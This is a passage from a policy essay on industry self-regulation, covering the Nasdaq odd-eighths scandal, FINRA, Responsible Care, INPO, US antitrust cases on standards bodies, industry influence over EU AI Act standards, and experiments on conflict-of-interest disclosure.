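Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a numerical game. A customer gives a broker money to invest. The investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, but the customer can't see which. A dishonest broker can therefore report 20 when the return is 200 and keep the other 180. If the SRO investigates and catches him, he loses everything.

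The customer can also keep the broker honest by offering a success fee, *f*, whenever he reports 200. How large it must be depends on *p*, the probability that the SRO investigates a report of 20. The brokers in this version dislike risk, and the value they put on money rises with its square root. A broker will tell the truth if

√*f* ≥ (1 − *p*) × √180, which means *f* ≥ (1 − *p*)² × 180.

If nobody investigates, the fee has to be 180, as much as the broker could have stolen. If the SRO investigates two-thirds of the reports, a fee of about 20 is enough. Lax policing therefore raises brokers' pay even though no broker in the model ends up cheating. This effect is limited because high fees drive away customers, each of whom has another use for the money, worth between 5 and 105.

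The table shows the three levels of investigation in the main version of the game, with fees and customer shares calculated from the game's settings. The two gains are in different units, so they can be compared down a column but not across a row.

| Reports the SRO investigates | Success fee | Customers who invest | Brokers' gain | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
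| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Left alone, the SRO chooses 32%, although customers would be better off at 67%.

Now suppose that a government regulator can see what the SRO does and add investigations of its own. Each government investigation costs 40, compared with 10 for one by the SRO, and customers bear the cost. If the SRO stays at 32%, a government that cares about customers will investigate another 32%. The brokers' gain then falls from 17 to 10, because fees are lower and the extra cost keeps some customers away. If the SRO does nothing, the government investigates 67% itself and the brokers get 8. But if the SRO investigates 67%, the government has no reason to add anything, and the brokers get 11. That is the most they can get, so they police themselves as strictly as the government would have on its own.

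The economic case for a supervised SRO is that customers gain 13 under the threat, but only 6 if the government does all the investigating at its higher cost. In another version, where half of the investments succeed, customers gain more from the government alone (37) than from an unsupervised SRO (23).

Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the game for money. By the last few of ten rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Most of the mistakes came from people playing the SRO, who had to anticipate the government's reply. But everyone could see the payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether a real government would notice lax policing or put customers ahead of the industry.

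Competition between self-regulators may not fix weak enforcement either. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* models two stock exchanges that police their own brokers and compete for trading. The model predicts a race to the bottom in enforcement if investors can't tell how well each exchange monitors its brokers.

### Nasdaq and the missing eighths

American stock dealers in the early 1990s behaved much like the unsupervised brokers in the model, although they had a government supervisor. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. A dealer quotes a price to buy a stock and a higher price to sell it, and earns some or all of the difference, called the spread. At the time, dealers quoted most stocks in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents).

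Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. The gap between their best buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at the quoted price and sold them at once would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth of a dollar. The pattern appeared in data for 1991 and again in early 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

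Christie and Schultz raised the possibility of tacit collusion. The Financial Economists Roundtable doubted that so many dealers could sustain it. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven dealers, and any of them could have offered customers a better price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began investigating in 1994 and explained in its 1996 report why few did. A dealer who received a customer's order usually filled it himself at the best price anyone was quoting. Quoting a better price therefore brought a dealer little new business and cut every dealer's profit on that stock, including his own.

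The SEC also found, from testimony and thousands of hours of taped telephone calls, that dealers enforced the custom. Dealers who used odd eighths on stocks with wide spreads got harassing calls, and others sometimes refused to trade with them. On Instinet, an anonymous trading system closed to the general public, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, so the difference is hard to explain by the stocks themselves. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later found that dealers narrowed spreads more when they could quote anonymously, which also suggests that they feared each other's reactions. The Justice Department found no evidence of an "express agreement" among all the dealers, but peer pressure seems to have been enough to maintain the custom.

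Spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell abruptly, by nearly half, when newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). The NASD may deserve part of the credit, because one of its executives had urged dealers at a May 24 meeting to narrow their spreads, but it had known about the custom for years.

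### What the dealers' association did with what it knew

In June 1990, members of the NASD's Trading Committee described the custom as an "ethic" and said that anyone who broke it could expect telephone calls. The committee, made up largely of dealers, decided that this was a matter for a trade association. In June 1992, a senior NASD executive wrote a memorandum about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The NASD's leaders received the memorandum but did not investigate.

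After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the findings. One contract with an outside economist gave it the right to block publication of his results for a payment of $1,000.

The NASD's structure made it unlikely to act against dealers. Committees made up mainly of people from member firms had to approve a disciplinary case before staff could bring it, and the same committees then heard the case. The NASD also treated regulation as customer service, and its managers asked firms to evaluate the examiners who inspected them.

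Accordingly, the NASD rarely brought cases against the larger firms. From 1991 to 1994 it brought six against them for refusing to trade at the prices they had quoted, then 13 in 1995 alone. Cases over late or inaccurate trade reports fell from nine in 1991 to three in 1994, then rose to 16. According to the SEC, the increases came because the NASD made these rules a priority once it learned that the SEC was concerned. The timing fits the DeMarzo model well, although the numbers are small and the dealers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity at the time.

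The NASD had answered to the SEC since its founding in 1939, so it had a supervisor throughout the scandal. In the model, the government sees how often the SRO investigates. The SEC opened its formal inquiry only in the fall of 1994, more than four years after the Trading Committee's discussion. The agency acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market and would have to be more vigilant.

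The NASD could be tough when members' conduct cost dealers money. Dealers hated the active trading that some smaller firms did through its Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled orders at dealers' quoted prices. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting violations of the system's rules, carried out special inspections and brought disciplinary cases. In New York, dealer-dominated committees delayed applications from firms that seemed likely to use the system heavily and pushed for restrictions on those firms. But when the smaller firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honor their quotes, an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints from possible disciplinary action.

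The SEC took no position on whether individual cases against these firms were justified, and some of the firms may well have broken the rules. But given the contrast, a count of disciplinary actions is a poor measure of an SRO's independence, because an association can punish members often and still protect its most powerful ones.

### From the NASD to FINRA

The SEC censured the NASD in 1996, and the association settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed that industry committees would no longer decide whether to bring cases and that professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary hearings. Industry members kept a majority on each hearing panel. The NASD also gave non-industry members a majority on its board, put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries, and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

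The SEC addressed spreads through its own rules instead of relying on the reformed NASD. From January 1997, these rules let the public's orders compete directly with dealers' quotes and made dealers' better prices on private systems visible on Nasdaq. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads then fell sharply without harm to market quality. Because this improvement came from government rules that made dealers compete, it is little evidence of whether the NASD had become better at disciplining its members.

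In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become FINRA, which some people now want to copy for AI developers. FINRA (2026) expects operating revenue of about $1.62 billion this year, mostly from fees on trades and on brokerage firms' revenue. About $110 million comes from other regulators that hire it.

FINRA's funding avoids the problem of the Ohio mayor who was paid only if he convicted. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains that the budget assumes no income from fines and that fines don't affect employees' pay. But the funding still creates a reason for leniency. In 2025 FINRA returned $150 million to its member firms in rebates, according to its annual financial report. Firms that get surplus money back have some reason to prefer a cheaper regulator, though there is no evidence that the rebates have weakened enforcement.

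FINRA says its board has 22 seats, with ten for the industry, eleven for the public and one for the chief executive. Public members can't have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Member firms elect seven of the industry members. According to FINRA, the board appoints the public members from a nominating committee's candidates. The public therefore has no direct say in who represents it. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

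Peirce argues in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA is no longer a true self-regulator because it is not accountable enough to the industry, and that it is also too unaccountable to the public for the government-like powers it holds. If she is right, the reforms weakened the dealers' control without giving anyone else much control.

FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number has been falling for about a decade. Brokers may be behaving better, FINRA may be concentrating on larger cases, or it may have become more lenient. Telling these apart would require an independent measure of misconduct, like the back-checks of pollution in Gujarat.

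### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers a better test, because researchers can compare members of its program with nonmembers. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988 to win back public trust. Members had to adopt the program's principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. But they reported their own progress, and for many years no outside auditor checked it.

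In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions, and adjusted the figures for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made.

Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others in the same line of business. Simply comparing members' pollution with nonmembers' would therefore have made the program look bad even if it worked. King and Lenox instead studied how quickly each firm improved, allowing for lasting differences between firms. Members improved no faster than nonmembers and, if anything, more slowly.

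This method can't correct for firms that join because they expect their emissions to rise. A company about to expand a dirty product line, for example, might join for the program's good name. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to avoid this problem, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins for all its plants at once, so conditions at its other plants can help predict whether any one plant belongs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used only this predicted part of membership to estimate the program's effect.

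They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sampled plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

The estimate assumes that conditions at a company's other plants affect a plant's pollution only through membership in the program. This may be false, since managers who tolerate pollution in Texas may also tolerate it in Ohio. Plants also report their own emissions to the federal database, so if the program made members measure more carefully, their reported emissions would rise even if their actual emissions did not. The 15.9% figure is therefore less secure than the more modest conclusion that both studies support, that the program did not make its members cleaner than they would otherwise have been.

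The program did better on accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's own equipment, kill its workers and turn the public against the whole industry, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company. Members therefore had much more to gain from the program's advice on preventing accidents than from its advice on pollution.

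In the early 2000s the association decided to require independent auditors to certify that each member has a proper system for managing safety and environmental risks. The association still requires this, which makes it harder for a company to join for the good name and do nothing. But a certificate confirms that a company has procedures, and a plant can follow them and still pollute heavily. Members also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The data in both pollution studies end before certification began, so they can't be used to judge whether it made members cleaner.

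### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

Defenders of self-regulation most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electric utilities founded in 1979, a few months after a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any company's plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry.

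This belief gave nuclear utilities a different incentive from that of the brokers in the DeMarzo model, who gain from lax policing at their customers' expense. A utility that tolerates carelessness at another utility risks its own reactors, which cost billions of dollars and can't be used for anything else. Utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, because most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

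About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced people on loan from other utilities, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and look for weaknesses. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives hear one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly rated utility has to face colleagues who believe he is endangering their companies. The ratings also affect what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurance company, which requires its members to belong to INPO.

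The public sees neither the ratings nor the inspection reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, has access to the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed it to withhold them from a group that had asked for copies. Secrecy probably makes plant employees more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings are too generous.

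One of INPO's best-known interventions suggests how much it relied on the NRC. According to Rees, INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for years to improve its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO sharply criticized the company's senior management, and its criticism soon helped to remove the chief executive and the president.

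American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 most had one or none. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Unplanned shutdowns are a reasonable sign of how well a plant is run, but they do not directly measure the risk of a meltdown, since meltdowns are too rare to count.

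It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no nonmembers for comparison. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also imposed many new requirements, improved operator training and stationed more inspectors permanently at plants. The operators gained experience as well.

Profit accounts for some of the later improvement. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies bought up reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that these changes raised reactors' output by about 10%, mostly through shorter shutdowns. The reactors belonged to INPO before and after the changes, so membership can't explain this gain.

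INPO's inspections also have limits. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

INPO probably made plants safer, since it gave utilities expert criticism and a strong reason to act on it. But the industry's safety improved for several reasons, so the common claim that INPO transformed it overstates INPO's role.

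### When members have a reason to be strict

The chemical industry's record is the best clue to what makes self-regulation work, because the same companies in the same program seem to have done well on accidents and badly on pollution. Members police each other when misconduct hurts them more than it benefits them. A nuclear accident would have hurt every utility, whereas Nasdaq's dealers made money from wide spreads. The NASD's campaign against the smaller trading firms fits the same pattern, so members' reasons for being strict may have nothing to do with protecting the public.

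A government regulator helps if it can find out what the SRO is doing. The NRC had its own inspectors at the plants and could read INPO's reports, whereas the SEC needed subpoenas and taped telephone calls to learn how dealers enforced their custom. The NRC could also close a plant, a penalty so costly that a utility had good reason to satisfy INPO first.

An SRO also needs a way to punish bad members, and the worst offenders must not control it. Responsible Care had few ways to punish a member that failed to improve. The NASD could fine or expel firms, but the dealers' committees decided when to do so. INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant, but its poor ratings raise insurance costs and embarrass chief executives in front of people whose opinions they value.

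Three industries are too few to show which of these conditions is essential, especially since the nuclear industry had all of them at once. At Peach Bottom, at least, fear of a shared disaster and years of pressure from other utilities were not enough until the NRC shut the plant down.

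## Do industry-run standards groups rule against competitors?

The NASD could be tough on smaller firms that cost its dealers money, and members of other industry bodies have used those bodies against competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court has decided three important cases of this kind, about a boiler part, plastic tubing for electrical wires, and tooth whitening.

### How a voluntary standard gets its force

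Private standards groups can't legally force anyone to follow their rules, but ignoring those rules can be expensive. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American organization, publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules that it revises every three years. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes the Code's influence in the 1980s. Many state and local governments adopted it as law with little or no change. Testing laboratories normally refused to certify electrical products that didn't meet it, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't follow it. Many inspectors, contractors and distributors also avoided products that didn't meet the Code, so a manufacturer could lose sales even where the Code had no legal force. Large buyers can also require compliance with a standard in their purchasing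 contracts.

European law gives some private standards a more formal role. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask standards organizations to write a "harmonised standard" to go with a law. If the Commission approves the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, a company that follows the standard then automatically counts as complying with the matching parts of the law.

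Influence over a standard is worth money to a firm with competitors. One sentence in the Electrical Code could shut a product out of much of the United States, so a firm that got the wording it wanted could block a competitor without cutting prices or improving its own product.

### A letter on the society's stationery

A company may not need to change a standard if it can influence how the standards group interprets it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). A boiler that runs short of water can overheat or explode, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a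 competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime McDonnell & Miller customer.

ASME relied on volunteers, many of them from industry, to answer questions about its codes. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the subcommittee in charge of this part of the boiler code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James helped draft the letter, ASME referred it to Hardin, and Hardin wrote the answer, which in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe. An ASME employee signed the answer, and it went out on ASME stationery as an "unofficial response". McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel.

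The clause they had asked about said the device had to be "so located" that it would cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge. It didn't mention time delays. It could be read as ruling out any delay, but a delayed device mounted a little higher could presumably cut off the fuel in time. As with Polymarket's ambiguous markets, both answers were defensible, so an interested party could choose the one that suited it.

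Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but customers remained wary even after the society replied. Hydrolevel sued once James's part in the letter became public. By then the damage was hard to undo, and the company eventually went bankrupt.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. It held that a standards society is liable under antitrust law when its officials misuse the authority it appears to have given them, whether or not the society approved or stood to benefit. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it could protect itself by staying ignorant of what its officials did. The ruling still lets competitors sit on standards committees, but it gives the society a strong financial reason to watch them.

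### Dentists and tooth whitening

James had to rely on ASME's authority, but North Carolina's dentists had the authority of the state. The State Board of Dental Examiners consisted of six dentists, a dental hygienist and one consumer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015). All six dentists had to be in practice, and other dentists elected them.

After dentists in the state began offering tooth whitening, people without a dental license started selling it for less. The Board received complaints and sent at least 47 letters ordering these competitors and related businesses to stop and warning them of criminal liability. The competitors left the market, according to the legal research service Midpage. Whitening by untrained people may well carry some risk, but a board of dentists was poorly suited to weigh that risk against the benefit of lower prices.

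American states can generally restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this immunity to a board whose majority competes in the market it regulates, unless the state actively supervises it. This means someone in the state government must review the board's anticompetitive acts and be able to reject them. The earlier Alabama optometrists case was about whether the accused would get a fair hearing. The whitening businesses closed without any hearing, so a right to an impartial one would have done little for them.

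### How steel makers outvoted plastic

The NFPA had better protection against self-interest than a board run by dentists. Panels of technical experts reviewed each proposed change to the Electrical Code, and no single interest could hold more than a third of a panel's seats, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). Standards groups call this kind of limit a balance rule.

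In 1978 a manufacturer called Carlon asked the NFPA to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit at the time was steel. An NFPA panel first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after Carlon supplied more evidence and demonstrated the product. The proposal next went to the NFPA's annual meeting in May 1980, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it.

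New members could vote after 30 days. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against plastic. Allied's 155 recruits included employees of two divisions that didn't sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' membership and travel. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when and how to vote, and none of them spoke to explain their opposition. The members sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390, which kept plastic conduit out of the 1981 Code.

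If all the recruits voted as instructed, the other voters favored plastic by 390 to 164, or about 70%. The recruits made up only 29% of the voters, so they alone would not have exceeded the panels' one-third limit even if it had applied to the whole meeting. Such a limit stops one interest from winning by itself, but the steel makers also had 164 other votes.

The votes were also cheap, at more than $430 each. A jury later found that exclusion from the Code had cost Carlon $3.8 million in profits, not counting any sales it lost because governments had adopted the Code as law.

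Until about April 18, the man in charge of Carlon's campaign believed that members couldn't move to send the proposal back to the panel. When he learned otherwise, the 30-day rule made it too late to recruit voters, although Carlon did seek support from the plastics industry, fire marshals and others. The waiting period, which might have discouraged last-minute recruiting, instead protected the side that had started recruiting first.

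The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was scientific reason to worry that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The NFPA approved plastic for buildings of fewer than three stories in its 1984 Code and for all buildings in 1987. The later approval for taller buildings suggests that the fear was more than a pretext, but the 1984 approval also suggests that the 1981 Code could have allowed plastic in small buildings.

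Allied argued that because so many governments adopt the Code, influencing it was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. It held that a party with a financial stake in a standard who helps a group of market participants decide on it can be liable for the harm the standard does directly in the market. Allied had broken none of the NFPA's rules, but the Court said that following a group's rules is no defense if they don't prevent biased decisions. The steel makers could still present evidence to the NFPA and lobby governments openly.

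This protection is limited. Most of the harm to competition came from governments adopting the Code, as Allied pointed out, and the damages covered none of that harm. The Court also ruled only in June 1988, after the NFPA had approved plastic conduit for all buildings. Lawsuits like this one may deter other companies from packing meetings, but they are too slow to correct a standard while it still matters.

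### Balance, open membership, comment and appeal

Standards groups usually answer charges of bias by pointing to balanced committees, open membership, public comment and a right of appeal. The NFPA had versions of all of these in 1980. Its balanced panel approved plastic conduit, but the balance rule didn't cover the later membership vote. Open membership let the steel makers bring in their voters. Members could comment before the panel gave its final approval, but recruits who had made no comment could still outvote everyone who had studied the proposal. When Carlon appealed, the NFPA's directors found that the steel makers had circumvented the rules without violating them, and let the result stand.

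The NFPA has since made its meetings harder to exploit. It told members at its 2024 meeting that their votes were only recommendations to its standards council (NFPA, 2024). An amendment that passes at the meeting also faces a committee ballot and then possibly an appeal. A company that wanted to repeat the steel makers' victory would now have to influence the committee or the council as well.

ASME's *Rules for Construction of Heating Boilers* (2017) also describes safeguards, stating that a balanced committee approved the code and that the public could comment on the draft. Those steps protect the writing of the code, but Hydrolevel was harmed by a private answer to a question about it. A balanced committee could prevent such an answer only if the whole committee saw it before it was sent.

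We can't tell from three Supreme Court cases how often standards groups treat competitors unfairly. ASME alone had more than 400 codes and standards, and part of such groups' purpose is to keep dangerous products off the market. But some unfair exclusions have probably never reached a court, because a company can't easily sue until it learns who influenced a ruling. Hydrolevel learned of James's role only later.

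### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The same questions now arise for the EU's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in schools, workplaces and courts. The Act's requirements include risk management and human oversight, but it leaves most of the technical details to harmonised standards. The Commission asked two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting them. Companies will assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). They will often use the standards to do so.

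A company whose internal procedures resemble the final standard will have less to change than its competitors. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their own policies as starting points for drafts. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. A large firm could gain an advantage this way without voting against a rival's product. A similar concern is that the biggest AI labs would write rules against smaller or open-weight developers if they ran their own regulator.

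Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, mostly makes a different complaint, that big technology companies want standards too weak to protect the public. Weak standards would usually be cheap for small competitors to meet too. Both complaints can be right, though, if a standard requires a lot of documentation but sets few firm limits. A large company with a compliance department could then meet it easily, a small one would struggle, and the public would gain little.

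CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched for people who mentioned their involvement online, particularly on LinkedIn. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

The headline figure counts consultants as industry; corporate representatives alone were 38%. Including consultants may be reasonable, because they don't have to declare publicly which clients they represent. The count is weaker evidence that a few technology giants dominate. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. Together they made up about a tenth of the total, and more than half of the corporate representatives were European.

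The European Commission has given two different answers about the balance. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the count of 143 people probably left out more than a quarter of them. People who advertise their committee work may also not be typical, and consultants have an obvious reason to advertise theirs.

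The European Commission gave the second answer in February 2026, in response to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission cited a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness and said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two answers may differ because the membership changed or because the sources classified members differently. If the survey counted self-employed consultants as independent, that group would have included many people whom Corporate Europe Observatory had counted as industry. Outsiders can't easily check, because the results are on a restricted online platform. Even the platform's membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them, so nobody can use it to enforce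 a balance rule.

National appointments can also make one company look like several independent participants. A company with offices in several EU countries can join the standards body in each and seek a place in each delegation. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organization BEUC, described a milder case, in which an expert from one country defended a comment by a colleague from another. The evidence so far is a handful of recollections, but if this is common, JTC 21 has the NFPA's old problem of coordinated voters who look like separate members.

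There is also evidence on the other side. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group that represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This gives smaller firms some influence over standards that would probably hurt them most if designed around a large company's procedures. Some working groups may also be short of volunteers. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport asked for more contributors to the group he leads on data and bias.

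The Commission has rejected a standard that big companies might have liked. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. But the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, didn't meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It objected that the standard deals with risks to the organization, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

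This kind of review is better at catching weak standards than ones that are unfair to competitors. The criteria the Commission described to the Ombudsman include agreement with the law, clear wording and reproducible tests. A standard could meet all of them and still be far more expensive for one company's rivals to follow than for that company. The Commission also says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets its legal aims.

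Public comment could help reveal such a problem. Anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC may comment on a draft, even without joining a national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. But the committee decides what to do with the comments, and a calendar presented in late 2025 sets strict time limits for dealing with them. Companies with several experts on the committee will find it easier to keep up.

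In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her coauthor Shaw argue that the European Commission should take over the most politically contested digital standards from private bodies and issue them as "common specifications." The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

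The Ombudsman found no maladministration on November 25, 2026, according to the case record accompanying the European Commission (2026) reply. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the finding doesn't settle whether JTC 21 itself is balanced.

When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February, it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act, and it was worried about the delays. Until it cites one, following a draft brings a company no legal benefit, and nobody can measure what the rules cost a company's competitors. Once a standard takes effect, researchers could compare compliance costs at companies that helped write it with those at similar companies that didn't. They would need to know who the drafters worked for, which CEN and CENELEC keep confidential.

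## Do disclosure, recusal and government supervision correct the problem?

Disclosure mainly informs other people, and in some experiments it made biased advice worse. If CEN and CENELEC published their drafters' employers, outsiders could check whether a few companies dominate Europe's AI standards, but the drafters might not change their behavior. Recusal goes further by restricting who may judge, and government supervision does so by checking what the judge does. Outside inspection has the best record of changing how interested parties behave.

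### Advice about a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure in an experiment in which students guessed the value of six jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value for a guesser.

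Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value. For about half of these advisers, the researchers disclosed this incentive in large type directly under the suggestion. All the advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows the averages for each group.

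| | No stake in a high guess | Stake, not disclosed | Stake, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. The guessers allowed for the stake, but not enough. The gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could be due to chance.

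Individual guesses were further off after disclosure, probably because some students ignored the warning and others overreacted to it. The average guess was almost exactly right, but only by accident, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed the average up toward the true value.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. An adviser may feel less guilty about exaggerating once the listener knows about his stake, an effect they call moral licensing. He may also exaggerate because he expects the listener to discount his advice. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

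The listeners' difficulty is easier to explain, because people find it hard to disregard a number they have just seen. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to mislead them in a particular direction. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

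The coin jars were an odd test because even honest advisers misjudged their value. A second experiment, with 261 people, therefore used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and so had a reputation to protect. Those who had to disclose a stake in a high guess wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisers without such a stake suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed stake suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their stake suggested $255,000.

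Sah, who has often worked with Loewenstein, later repeated the house experiment and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. The effect on listeners was much less clear. Neither experiment gave much evidence that disclosure made listeners' estimates less accurate, but when she combined the two, listeners earned less with disclosure.

### Advisers who can turn the stake down

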